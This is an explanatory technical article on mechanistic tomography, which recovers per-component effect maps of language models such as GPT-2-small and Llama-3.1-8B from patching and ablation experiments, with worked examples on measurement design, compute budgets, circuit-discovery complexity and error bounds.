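# Mechanistic tomography of neural networks: recovering internal effect maps from interventions

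## What is an internal effect map, and why must it be reconstructed?

Mechanistic tomography is a way to find how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. An analyst changes a selection of parts while the network runs, records how far the output moves, repeats this with other selections, and then solves for each part's contribution. The resulting list of contributions is an internal effect map. The name comes from medical imaging, where a scanner passes X-rays through a body at many angles and a computer works out the interior from the shadows. The approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations.

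### The network and the running example

GPT-2-small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a passage of text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model assigns a higher probability to that token coming next. The model computes the logits through a series of layers, and the intermediate numbers it produces for a particular input are its activations. Activations vary with the input, while the weights are fixed after training.

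GPT-2-small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the running hidden representation that passes between layers. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the information at each token separately. GPT-2-small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, or 144 heads in total.

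Now give the model an unfinished sentence: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to". Its sensible continuation is "Bob". Researchers call this task indirect-object identification, or IOI, and it has become a standard test case since Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2-small's handling of it to a small group of attention heads in 2022. To study it, the analyst needs a single number that registers how well the model is doing. The usual choice is logit(Bob) minus logit(Alice). When this margin is positive, the model prefers Bob to Alice, and a margin of 1 makes Bob about 2.7 times as probable. (Some third word could still outrank both names, and the margin would not show it.)

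The readout is the number whose change the analyst records. It can be a difference of logits or another measure, such as accuracy on a test set.

### Why the effects are not there to be read

An attention head's contribution to the Bob–Alice margin in GPT-2-small is the difference between the margin the network produces and the margin it would produce if that head behaved differently. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect all its weights and activations, but this difference is not among them, because one run gives only the first margin.

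The second half can't be reliably guessed from the size of weights or activations. *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested this in 22 models, some trained on text and some on DNA sequences. The researchers looked at the last weight matrix of an MLP block, in which each row writes one coordinate of the block's output. In every model they picked a row with an exceptionally large activation, set it to zero, and measured the change in the model's loss, which is its average error on the prediction task it was trained for. The change ranged from a 0.79% fall in one model to a 699% rise in another. Large weights were an even worse guide. When the researchers deleted the rows with the largest weights in the same layers, excluding the chosen row, the median rise in loss was only 0.11%.

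Large activations helped the researchers find important rows. In 19 of the 22 models, the row they chose this way mattered more than the typical large-weight row. But they had to delete a row to learn how much it mattered, because they couldn't determine this from the size of its activation. In one layer of the text model SmolLM2-1.7B, deleting the row with the fourth-largest activation did about 130 times as much damage as deleting the row with the second-largest.

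The analyst therefore has to intervene, which means deliberately changing one or more components while the network runs and then reading the output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a range of examples: setting a neuron to zero, replacing the computation of a group of units with a simpler function, or copying in an activation from another run. The result is deterministic for a fixed prompt and intervention, but sampling prompts and interventions introduces randomness. This matters because an effect map normally reports averages over many prompts.

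The term "component" is deliberately broad. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists the usual candidates, which range from the whole residual stream at one layer and token to single heads, single neurons and the features extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a second, smaller network that learns to describe activations with a few active features at a time). The set of components the analyst chooses is the basis of the map, and the map depends on this choice. Some bases come with the network, but *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding a direction that mixes many neurons takes an extra tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder.

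For the effect of a single component, Mueller and colleagues use a definition from the statistics of causation, the indirect effect. Write m for the readout and z for the component's activation. Then

indirect effect = m(z at its natural value) − m(z set to another value).

In the IOI example, the effect is the ordinary Bob–Alice margin minus the margin after the change. A positive effect means the component was raising Bob's margin over Alice, since interfering with it made the margin drop, and a negative effect means it was lowering that margin.

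Measuring such effects one at a time takes a run per component for every prompt, and n components have 2ⁿ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144 heads. Reconstruction instead uses a manageable set of measurements, each mixing the effects of several components, and infers the effects from them.

### The measurement equation

The whole scheme fits in one line:

y = Ax + w

The unknown is x, the effect map, which has one entry per component, or 144 for the heads of GPT-2-small. The vector y holds the measured responses, one per intervention; in the IOI example each is a drop in the margin. The design matrix A has a row for every intervention and a column for every component. Each row is a mask that records what the intervention changed, with 1 for a component replaced entirely, 0 for one left alone and 0.5 for one moved halfway. When every change in an experiment has the same partial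 strength, analysts commonly divide the responses by that strength instead and keep the mask entries at 0 and 1. The residual w is the part of each response that the sum of the effects does not predict, whether because of nonlinear behaviour in the network, sampling error or a badly chosen basis.

The analyst knows A, having chosen it, and measures y. The task is to find x without knowing w.

Suppose an analyst is studying three heads. Removing heads 1 and 2 together lowers the margin by 2.0, and removing heads 2 and 3 instead lowers it by 1.0. If w is zero, these results give two equations in three unknowns, and many maps fit them perfectly. Heads 1, 2 and 3 could contribute (2, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) or (0, 2, −1) to the margin, where the negative value means that head 3 lowers it. These maps disagree about every head, and repeating either measurement would average out noise without showing which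 map is correct.

A third mask, removing heads 1 and 3, settles the matter.

| Heads removed | Mask (row of A) | Drop in margin | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2.0 | x₁ + x₂ = 2.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.0 | x₂ + x₃ = 1.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.0 | x₁ + x₃ = 1.0 |

Adding the first and third equations and subtracting the second gives 2x₁ = 2.0, so x₁ = 1, and then x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The analyst can recover each head's effect without testing any head alone because the masks vary independently. If heads 1 and 2 had always been included or excluded together, their columns in A would be identical, and the analyst could not tell from the data which of the two was responsible.

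Three equations in three unknowns have an exact solution even when the readings are wrong. If noise had changed the last drop to 1.2, the solution would have been 1.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The fit would still have been perfect, because the error would have gone into the estimated effects and left no residual. To detect such errors, the analyst can keep some interventions out of the fitting and use them only to test the map's predictions. These are called held-out interventions. In this example, the analyst could remove all three heads, for which the map from the original readings predicts a drop of 2.0. If the measured drop is 2.6, something is missing from the map, and finding this out took only one more measurement.

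The usual score for such tests is R², which is 1 when the predictions are perfect, 0 when they do no better than always guessing the average response, and negative when they do worse.

### One equation, different quantities

Several established techniques are special cases of y = Ax + w, but they do not necessarily measure the same thing.

The simplest method is activation patching on one component at a time. As Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, the analyst picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second with one activation replaced by the saved one and measures how the output changes. In the IOI example, the first prompt might end "Bob gave a book to", which makes Alice the right answer. Copying one head's output from that run into the original run shows how much the margin depends on the head's information about who is giving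 the book. Each mask has a single 1, so A is the identity matrix and the map can be read directly from the responses. Each entry is the effect of a full-sized change to one component while the others are not changed directly, though later layers still react to the patch.

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of importing one from another prompt. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero is not a special activation value for the network. They generally prefer pairs of prompts to either method, since a pair isolates one difference and holds the rest constant. Ablating several components at once gives masks with several 1s, as in the three-head case, so the analyst has to solve for the map. If effects add, the solution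 matches the map from ablating one component at a time with the same replacement. Otherwise, each entry blends the component's effects across the combinations tested.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component. A gradient gives the rate at which the readout changes with each activation, and a single backward pass computes these rates for all components. Multiplying each rate by the size of the intended change gives the estimate. In the equation, this corresponds to masks with a single entry, in the limit of an infinitely small intervention.

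How far apart the answers can lie is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose two heads can each supply "Bob", so that losing one hardly matters and losing both is serious. Let a₁ and a₂ run from 0 (head intact) to 1 (head gone), and let the drop in the margin be

0.2a₁² + 0.2a₂² + 1.6a₁a₂.

Patching out either head alone has an effect of 0.2, while patching out both has an effect of 2.0. The gradient at the intact network is exactly zero for both heads because the curve starts flat. If the analyst fits y = Ax + w by least squares to three masks (head 1 gone, head 2 gone, both gone), each head gets an effect of 0.73. That map overpredicts the effect of losing one head (0.73 instead of 0.2) and underpredicts the effect of losing both (1.47 instead of 2.0).

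So the same head has an effect of 0, 0.2 or 0.73, depending on the method, and all three values are calculated correctly. The gradient measures the effect of scaling one head down very slightly. Patching measures the effect of removing it completely while the other head stays in place. The regression finds the additive map that best fits the results of three particular removals. An effect map is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the kind and size of the interventions used and the prompts over which the measurements were averaged. Much of the apparent disagreement between methods may come only from differences in these choices.

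### Two kinds of access

What an analyst can measure depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they can compute gradients through the network and second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change. With forward-only access, they can change activations and read the output, but they have no gradients.

Forward-only access requires someone to run the model with its internals open to editing. A typical commercial interface does not allow this: it accepts and returns text, perhaps with some token probabilities, but offers no way to switch off an attention head partway through a computation. When an analyst can edit the internals but lacks gradients, the reason is usually the readout. The score may depend on whether the model solved a problem after writing a long answer, or on what it did after consulting a search tool. The path from activation to score then includes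 steps that ordinary differentiation cannot handle, such as the random choice of each word. The analyst can still intervene and count successes.

Analysts with full access often use both kinds of measurement. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* uses gradients to identify internal states in a Qwen3 model that may be influential, then zeroes those states and compares the loss of accuracy with that from matched control interventions. It uses the gradient score only to choose what to test, not as causal evidence.

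### Where the idea and the name come from

Before the equation was applied to neural networks, the statistician Yehuda Vardi used it in a 1996 paper on what he called network tomography. The problem is to estimate how much traffic flows between each pair of points in a communication network from counts taken on individual links. A link's count is the sum of the traffic on all routes that cross it, so the counts are y, the unknown route volumes are x, and A records which routes use which links. The same mathematics applies to neural networks, but interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can choose the masks, whereas Vardi had to take the routes as given.

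The second ancestor is compressed sensing, a theory developed in the mid-2000s by Candès, Romberg, Tao and others. It shows how to recover a long list of unknowns from fewer measurements than there are unknowns, provided that only a few of the unknowns are large and the measurements mix them in a suitable way. Firooz and Roy applied it to network tomography in 2010. The practice of intervening on the insides of language models developed separately and later. Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with popularising it in 2020, with a method that assigned causal importance scores to neurons and attention heads.

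Vijay Erramilli brought these strands together under the name "mechanistic tomography" in a single-author preprint of August 2026. The preprint takes its recovery theorems from earlier literature and mainly adds a common notation and a procedure that starts with the least demanding measurements, tests the map on held-out interventions, and moves to a richer kind of map only if the errors make it necessary. A sequel dated 1 September, *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), presents mechanistic tomography as the problem of designing probes and interventions that recover hidden mechanisms and effect maps. It treats whether a map is good enough to act on as a separate question. The similarly named "linear artificial tomography", a different method from 2023, contrasts activations from different prompts to find a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept. It does not measure the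 effects of components.

As of early October 2026, the preprint has no known revision, peer-reviewed version or published criticism. This is unsurprising for a paper a few weeks old, but it means that the only support for its experimental results is one researcher's account and code.

Tzanakakis and colleagues applied the procedure to DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, in its only known use by other researchers. They weakened or deleted ten MLP rows in various combinations and compared maps of increasing complexity on 20 held-out combinations at each strength. With the rows at half strength, adding up the separately measured effects of single rows gave an R² of −0.023, slightly worse than predicting the average. Fitting an effect for each row raised R² to 0.517, and adding a term for every pair of rows raised it to 0.888. With the rows deleted, adding the pair terms raised R² from 0.581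 to 0.790. This is decent evidence that people other than the inventor can apply the procedure and learn from it, but it doesn't test the preprint's own results, which nobody else appears to have reproduced.

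## How much does it cost to probe every component?

Mapping the heads of GPT-2-small one at a time takes little compute. With 100 IOI prompts, the analyst runs each prompt once untouched and once more for each of the 144 heads, with only that head removed. That makes 14,500 forward passes (trips through the network from input to logits), which a single graphics card can run in minutes. The analyst needs more compute to test smaller components or combinations of components, or to use a readout that takes many passes to obtain.

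### Counting the masks

A set of n components has n single effects, n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for important heads in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers of 32 heads) and Qwen-2.5-14B (48 layers of 40 heads).

| Components | Singles | Pairs | Digits in the number of subsets |
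|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small heads | 144 | 10,296 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B heads | 1,024 | 523,776 | 309 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B heads | 1,920 | 1,842,240 | 578 |

Qwen-2.5-14B has less than twice as many heads as Llama-3.1-8B but 3.5 times as many pairs of heads. Testing every subset is infeasible for all three models, so the choice is usually whether to test heads only individually or also in pairs.

Calculating the interaction between two components requires the effect of each one alone as well as their joint effect. In the earlier example of two heads that can each supply "Bob", the interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects, 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6. A full map of the singles and pairs of n components therefore takes n + n(n − 1)/2 masks, or 524,800 for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

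Greedy search needs far fewer evaluations and still picks up some combined effects. In the version that Bair and colleagues used as a baseline, the analyst tests the removal of each head in turn, leaves out the head whose removal does the most damage, and repeats the sweep on the remaining network. Five rounds on Llama-3.1-8B take about 5,120 evaluations. Removing the five heads found this way lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, by 55.4 percentage points, compared with 47.9 points for the top five from a single sweep. The gap was wider on a test that counted swear words, where the count fell by 87.5% with greedy search and 59.9% with the single sweep. Greedy search probably does better because its later rounds test each head in a network that has already lost others, but it follows only one path through the possible combinations.

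### Smaller components, larger counts

Analysts often want to know whether a component matters and where in the sentence. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, therefore counted each component once per token position. If each word and the comma is one token, the sentence about Alice, Bob and the book has 14 tokens, so GPT-2-small's 144 heads become 2,016 components, which form about 2 million pairs.

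Neurons are far more numerous. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in 2022, Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one at a time would take 2.7 billion forward passes for each pair of prompts. Treating each neuron as one component across all positions would cut this to about 2.6 million, but the results would no longer show at which positions the neuron acts. Averaging over prompt pairs multiplies either figure by the number of pairs, which is 120 even for the reduced IOI dataset in the same work, built from only six names.

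The components can also be edges, the connections in a circuit diagram. An edge patch changes what one component receives from another while the other receivers still get the original signal. Every head writes to the residual stream, so it can influence any head in a later layer. With L layers of H heads, the number of head-to-head edges is

H² × L(L − 1)/2,

which gives 507,904 for Llama-3.1-8B. This is close to the number of pairs because only pairs within the same layer are missing. The measurements differ, though: an edge effect describes one route of influence, while a pair effect describes the loss of both heads.

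This growth can occur even when a method doesn't test edges individually. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) infers edges between neurons with a regression method called CircuitLasso. The computation needed to fit the regression grows with L(L − 1)d²/2 for L locations in the network, each of width d. This formula doesn't count the number of interventions.

Sparse-autoencoder features can take fewer tests than neurons. An autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, but most are inactive on any given token, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features for every 500 neurons, which cuts the number of components to test by a factor of 25 to 50. This reduction applies to one token of one prompt. If the analyst copies in activations from a second prompt,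 they must also test any feature active there, and most features may be active somewhere in a large dataset.

### What one mask costs

Measuring the Bob–Alice margin under one mask takes one forward pass per prompt. If the analyst patches in activations from a second prompt, that prompt needs its own pass, but the saved activations can be reused for every mask.

Scoring a mask on maths problems takes much more compute, because the model has to write out an answer and each token it generates takes another forward pass. Bair and colleagues scored each mask on 100 GSM8K problems when looking for maths heads, but on only six prompts when looking for heads involved in swearing. Removing each head of Llama-3.1-8B in turn takes 1,024 masks, which at those rates requires 102,400 maths answers or 6,144 replies about swear words.

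The number of problems also limits how precise the map can be. The intact Llama-3.1-8B solves 78.5% of GSM8K. An accuracy near that level has a standard error of about 4 points when measured on 100 randomly chosen problems, and reducing it to 1 point would take roughly 1,700 problems. Using the same problems with and without the head removes part of the error, since many answers stay correct or stay wrong. Bair and colleagues report that 100 problems kept the ranking of heads stable, though they did little tuning of this number. That is enough for their purpose, because removing the top maths head alone lowers accuracy by 28.1 points, but it is too few for an accurate map of all 1,024 heads, most of which presumably have effects much smaller than the sampling error.

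### One budget worked through

Suppose an analyst wants to measure how the heads of Llama-3.1-8B affect GSM8K accuracy, using 100 problems per mask. As round guesses, assume that each answer is 200 tokens long and that the hardware generates 2,000 tokens per second across many answers at once. Each mask then requires generating 100 × 200 = 20,000 tokens. This count leaves out reading the problems and the single run of the intact model.

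| Search | Masks | Generated tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head once | 1,024 | 20.5 million | 2.8 hours |
| Greedy, five rounds | 5,120 | 102 million | 14 hours |
| All singles and pairs | 524,800 | 10.5 billion | 61 days |

The totals scale with the assumptions. If the model reasoned for 10,000 tokens before answering, every row would take 50 times as much compute, and the single sweep would take six days. Measuring a logit margin on 100 short prompts instead of generating maths answers would cut the number of forward passes for all the singles and pairs by a factor of 200, to 52.5 million.

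Probing every head individually takes three hours, which is ordinary for an experiment. Probing every pair takes 61 days on one machine, but it would take one day on 61 machines because the masks don't depend on one another. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) therefore seems too pessimistic about heads when it states that the compute needed for activation patching grows linearly with the number of components and quickly becomes prohibitive in large models. That description fits neurons much better. Kramár and colleagues, who developed their method for such fine-grained components, say that patching large components on short prompts poses no performance problem.

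### Stopping before the end

An analyst who can't run all n probes might test only some of the components. Suppose that removing 1,023 of the 1,024 heads, one at a time, has produced no change. It may be that no single head matters, or the remaining head may carry the entire effect. The 1,023 results are the same either way, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases. Erramilli presents this as a minimax result, which concerns the best guarantee any strategy can give against the least favourable map. Choosing each head based on earlier results doesn't help, because every earlier result was zero.

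The guarantee is a poor guide to what usually happens. If five heads matter and the analyst tests a random half of the 1,024, the chance of finding at least one is about 97%, but the chance of finding all five is only about 3%. Testing half the heads may therefore be enough to show that some head matters, but it is unlikely to produce a complete list. Knowing which layers tend to hold the important heads would improve both odds.

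The limit also depends on each mask changing only one component. A mask that removes 512 heads tests them all at once, and if a single head produces the whole effect, ten rounds of halving the group will find it. Real maps are rarely that simple, but when only a few components matter, masks that change many components at once can need far fewer than n measurements. If the map could take any form, finding n unknown effects still requires n independent equations.

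Using gradients is another way to avoid the limit. According to Kramár and colleagues, attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many components there are. They used it to decide which components to patch first, then counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the K components with the largest effects. This count can't fall below K because each of those components has to be patched. In their 2024 tests on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed fewer passes than any of the alternatives that didn't use gradients, and those alternatives needed fewer than patching everything in arbitrary order. The tests evaluated only the ranking, not how closely the estimated effects matched the true ones, so they don't show how many passes an accurate map of every component would take.

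Gradients help less with pairs of components. Zhang and Wang estimate that measuring all the joint terms for n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products, each of which calculates how the gradient changes along one direction. In principle, n products may be enough, because one product, differentiated with respect to all components together, gives the local interaction of one component with every other.

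### Is finding a circuit a hard problem?

So far we have counted measurements. Complexity theory instead studies how much computation a problem requires, even when the whole network is available for inspection. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied this for MLPs in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, treating a circuit as a subset of the neurons. One problem they considered is deciding whether ablating some set of at most k neurons changes the network's output on a given input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, as is a similar problem about patching. A proposed set is easy to check, but no known algorithm can find one in every network in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty.

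Finding a small circuit that reproduces the output on every possible input is harder still. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and even checking a candidate circuit is difficult because it requires ruling out failures across a vast number of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also found easier versions. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. An algorithm can find such a circuit by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last neuron back.

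Estimating single effects is still easy, since it takes n masks and computing time proportional to n. The difficulty is in finding the best subset. If effects added exactly, the analyst could lower the margin by a given amount with the fewest removals by sorting the heads by effect and removing them from the top. This shortcut fails when heads interact. A complete table of pair effects wouldn't restore it, because choosing the best k components from such a table is NP-hard in general.

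The proofs also concern the worst case, which can include networks whose weights no training process would produce, so a search method may still work well on trained models. On the usual assumptions, the proofs do rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on all networks. An analyst therefore needs further tests before treating the largest entries of an effect map as the smallest circuit.

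Hadad, Katz and Bassan, in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), distinguish several grades of minimality for this reason. They include a case in which removing any one component breaks a circuit but removing a certain pair does not. For example, suppose one head raises the margin by 3, another lowers it by 3, and the margin must stay within 1 of its original value. A search that deletes one head at a time will keep both, since each deletion moves the margin by 3. A researcher who saw the entries 3 and −3 in the effect map could try removing the two heads together, which takes one more mask to test.

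## When does an intervention measure a simple sum of effects?

The equation y = Ax + w is useful only if the residual w is small. Lemma 1 of Erramilli's preprint limits the size of w. Roughly, a sum of separate effects works well as a description when the changes are small, but not so small that measurement error obscures them.

### From one mask to one equation

Start with a single prompt. Let h be the activations at the point of intervention, written as one long list of numbers, and let f be the readout that the rest of the network produces from h. (To keep the earlier signs, f can be logit(Alice) minus logit(Bob), which rises by as much as the Bob–Alice margin drops.) Each component i has a direction dᵢ, which is the change in h that replaces the component entirely. A mask a = (a₁, …, aₙ) combines these directions into one:

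Da = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where D is the matrix whose columns are the directions. The analyst adds ε times Da to the activations. At ε = 1 this is the full replacement, and at ε = 0.1 it goes a tenth of the way. However many heads the mask touches, the intervention moves the network along one straight line in activation space, so it is enough to know how f changes along a line.

By Taylor's theorem,

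f(h + εDa) − f(h) = ε g·Da + (ε²/2)(Da)ᵀH(Da).

Here g is the gradient of f at h, and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point between h and h + εDa. The first term is the change in f if its slope stayed constant, and the second corrects for curvature.

The first term is a sum over components, g·Da = a₁(g·d₁) + … + aₙ(g·dₙ). Each g·dᵢ is the initial rate at which the readout changes when only component i moves. Its average over prompts is xᵢ, the component's local effect. Averaging the response over prompts and dividing by ε therefore turns the first term into a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, which is the mask's row of A multiplied by x. The division leaves the curvature term with one factor of ε instead of two.

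Now suppose that L limits the curvature, so that (Da)ᵀH(Da) is never larger in size than L‖Da‖² anywhere the intervention can reach, where ‖Da‖ is the length of the change. Adding the errors made in measuring the response gives the lemma:

|w| ≤ (L/2)·ε·E‖Da‖² + τ/ε + ν,

where E is the average over prompts. The first term covers curvature and grows with the size of the intervention. In the second, τ is the largest possible error in the measured change before the analyst divides it by ε, so small interventions magnify it. The last term, ν, covers sampling error that remains after the division and doesn't grow as ε shrinks. Every mask supplies one such equation, and together they make up y = Ax + w.

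The earlier example of two heads that can each supply "Bob" illustrates the first term. The drop in the margin was 0.2a₁² + 0.2a₂² + 1.6a₁a₂, and both local effects were zero. Moving both heads by ε lowers the margin by 2.0ε², and dividing by ε gives 2.0ε. All of this is residual, because the local map predicts no change. The strongest curvature in any direction is L = 2 and the squared length of the mask (1, 1) is 2, so the bound is also 2.0ε. For a mask that moves only one head, the residual is 0.2ε and the bound is ε, five times the residual.

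### How large should the change be?

To find the best ε for a family of masks, let κ² be the largest value of E‖Da‖² in the family. The part of the bound that depends on ε is then

(L/2)κ²ε + τ/ε.

Its derivative, Lκ²/2 − τ/ε², is zero at

ε* = √(2τ/(Lκ²)).

The two terms are equal at this point. For example, with τ = 0.01, L = 0.5 and κ² = 1, ε* = √0.04 = 0.2.

| ε | Curvature term (0.25ε) | Magnified error (0.01/ε) | Total |
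|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The analyst doesn't need to find the optimal ε exactly. Halving it to 0.1 or doubling it to 0.4 raises the total only to 0.125.

The square root comes from a much older problem, estimating a slope from noisy function values. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives the best step as about 2√(ε_f/|φ″|), where ε_f is the largest error in one function value and φ″ is the second derivative. The slope estimate uses two function values, so the error in their difference can reach 2ε_f. Putting τ = 2ε_f and κ² = 1 into the formula for ε* gives the same step.

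The obstacle is that nobody hands the analyst L. Shi and colleagues avoid estimating the curvature by checking whether it is visible above the noise. They evaluate the function at the starting point, at a step h and at 4h, then compute

|f(4h) − 4f(h) + 3f(0)| / (8ε_f).

The numerator is zero for a straight line, so only curvature and noise contribute to it. A ratio below 1.5 means the step is too small, and a ratio above 6 means it is too large. In the worked example, ε_f is 0.005 and curvature contributes 75h² to the ratio, which is 0.19 at a step of 0.05, 3 at 0.2 and 75 at 1. Noise can shift each value by at most 1, so the test rejects steps of 0.05 and 1 and accepts 0.2. An analyst could run the test on a few typical masks before collecting the rest, which would require a few extra runs per mask and an estimate of the noise.

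Shi and colleagues also note that central differences can be more accurate on noisy functions. The analyst would intervene with +ε and then with −ε, subtract the second readout from the first and divide by 2ε, which cancels the second-order term. For a head, the negative change means amplifying its output instead of reducing it. Amplifying the output is easy, but the local effect then describes behaviour on both sides of normal, and each mask needs two altered runs.

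### Pairing the runs

Much of the error in τ is avoidable. Suppose the Bob–Alice margin has a standard deviation of 2 logits across prompts, and the analyst measures the clean margin on 100 prompts and the altered margin on 100 others. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.28 logits even if the intervention does nothing. Dividing by ε = 0.2 raises this to 1.4 logits, enough to hide most single-head effects.

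If both runs use the same 100 prompts, each prompt's own margin cancels in the subtraction. The responses still vary because some prompts depend more on the altered heads than others, but this variation shrinks in proportion to ε. Dividing by ε makes its size constant, which is why it belongs in ν. If the divided responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05 at any small ε.

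Pairing also changes how much extra prompts reduce the error. At the best ε, the first two terms of the bound add up to √(2τLκ²), so halving their sum requires a fourfold cut in τ. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so the analyst would need 16 times as many unpaired prompts. Halving the error in ν takes only four times as many.

Some error remains after pairing. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a small intervention may change a logit by less than the rounding error. Words sampled during generation can also differ between the two runs. If τ were zero, the formula would give ε* = 0 and the smallest possible change would be best, which amounts to taking the gradient. The trade-off therefore matters most for coarse or random readouts, and much less for a difference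 of logits computed at high precision.

### How many components at once?

Mask density, written ρ, is the share of components that one mask changes. Changing 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B gives a density of about 2%. Density alone doesn't determine how far the activations move, so its effect on w depends on the analyst's convention for the step size.

If the heads' directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a mask that moves 20 heads by the full ε each has a squared length of 20. The curvature bound is then 20 times as large as for one head, and ε* is about 4.5 times smaller. Erramilli suggests dividing every mask entry by √(ρn), the square root of the expected number of selected components. The 20 heads then move by 0.22ε each, and the total distance is the same as for one head moving by ε. Without this scaling, 5% masks may give worse results than 2% masks only because their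 steps are longer.

Normalising the length doesn't determine which density is best. Denser masks test each component more often but move it less, and heavily overlapping masks can make the effects harder to separate. Erramilli accounts for this by multiplying the whole bound by a factor for how much the recovery method can amplify errors, which also changes with density.

Even after normalisation, the mask determines the size of the curvature error w, and the error is the same on every repetition. This differs from the noise in a textbook measurement problem, which comes from the instrument, doesn't depend on what the analyst chooses to measure, and averages out over repeated readings. In the two-head example, with both masks scaled to length 1, the residual is 0.2ε for one head and 1.0ε for the pair, because the pair moves the network in a direction where the readout curves more sharply.

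Errors of this kind can be mistaken for effects. If the analyst measures the two single masks and the joint mask at ε = 0.5, then fits an additive map by least squares, each head gets an effect of 0.37, although both local effects are zero. Repeating the measurements at the same step size gives 0.37 again, but repeating them at ε = 0.25 gives 0.18, and this change reveals the error.

Halving the strength of an intervention may not be enough to make its effects add in a real network. In the DNABERT-2 experiment by Tzanakakis and colleagues, the fitted additive map predicted slightly worse with the rows at half strength than with them deleted. The experiment tested so few combinations that this difference may be chance, but the results show no sign that the weaker intervention was more additive.

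### When the bound does not apply

The lemma requires a readout that is twice differentiable, with no kinks or jumps. Most of a modern transformer meets this requirement. According to Zhang and Wang, the GeLU and SiLU functions common in MLP blocks and the softmax in attention are smooth, as are normalisation layers unless their input has zero variance. The older ReLU function has a kink at zero.

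The score is more often the problem. If a model always writes its most probable token, a slight change in its activations usually leaves every maths answer the same, and a slightly larger change flips some of them, so accuracy moves in jumps and has no useful slope. If the model samples its tokens, the probability of a correct answer changes smoothly, and in principle the bound applies to that probability. But the analyst has to estimate it from successes and failures, and an error of 4 points in the measured accuracy becomes 20 points after division by ε = 0.2.

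Even for smooth readouts, the constants are hard to estimate, and a bound that relies on estimates can be loose in most cases and still fail in some. Zhang and Wang estimated a similar constant, for how fast the Hessian changes, from three points along the path of each patch. Their error bound held for 82% of the component–prompt pairs they tested in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median slack of 3.4 and 7.6 times, respectively.

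With full ablation, the analyst cannot choose ε. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 3 on the current prompt, 2 on average and 2.5 on a second prompt. Zero ablation changes it by −3, mean ablation by −1 and patching from the second prompt by −0.5. Each replacement fixes the size of the step and, in a space of many dimensions, its direction. The analyst could replace the output only partially, but would then be measuring something other than the effect of removal.

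The usual answer is to estimate the finite effect instead. The entry xᵢ is then the response to replacing component i completely, so there is no division by ε to magnify the noise. A component's own curvature becomes part of its effect, and only the failure of effects to add stays in the residual. When both heads are removed in the two-head example, w falls from 2.0 to 1.6 because each head now has an effect of 0.2. However, Lemma 1 covers only the local map, so it doesn't guarantee that finite effects add, and the analyst has to test this on held-out interventions.

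The gap between the two targets is often large. Zhang and Wang compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of patching in 14 model-task combinations. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the smallest and largest effects. On the IOI task it stayed between 15% and 22% in models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, so larger models were not clearly more or less linear. In Pythia-410M, one of these models, adding the curvature measured at the starting point raised the error from 22% to 47%. The step was so long that the curvature at its start no longer described the rest of the path, which is why L has to cover everything the intervention can reach.

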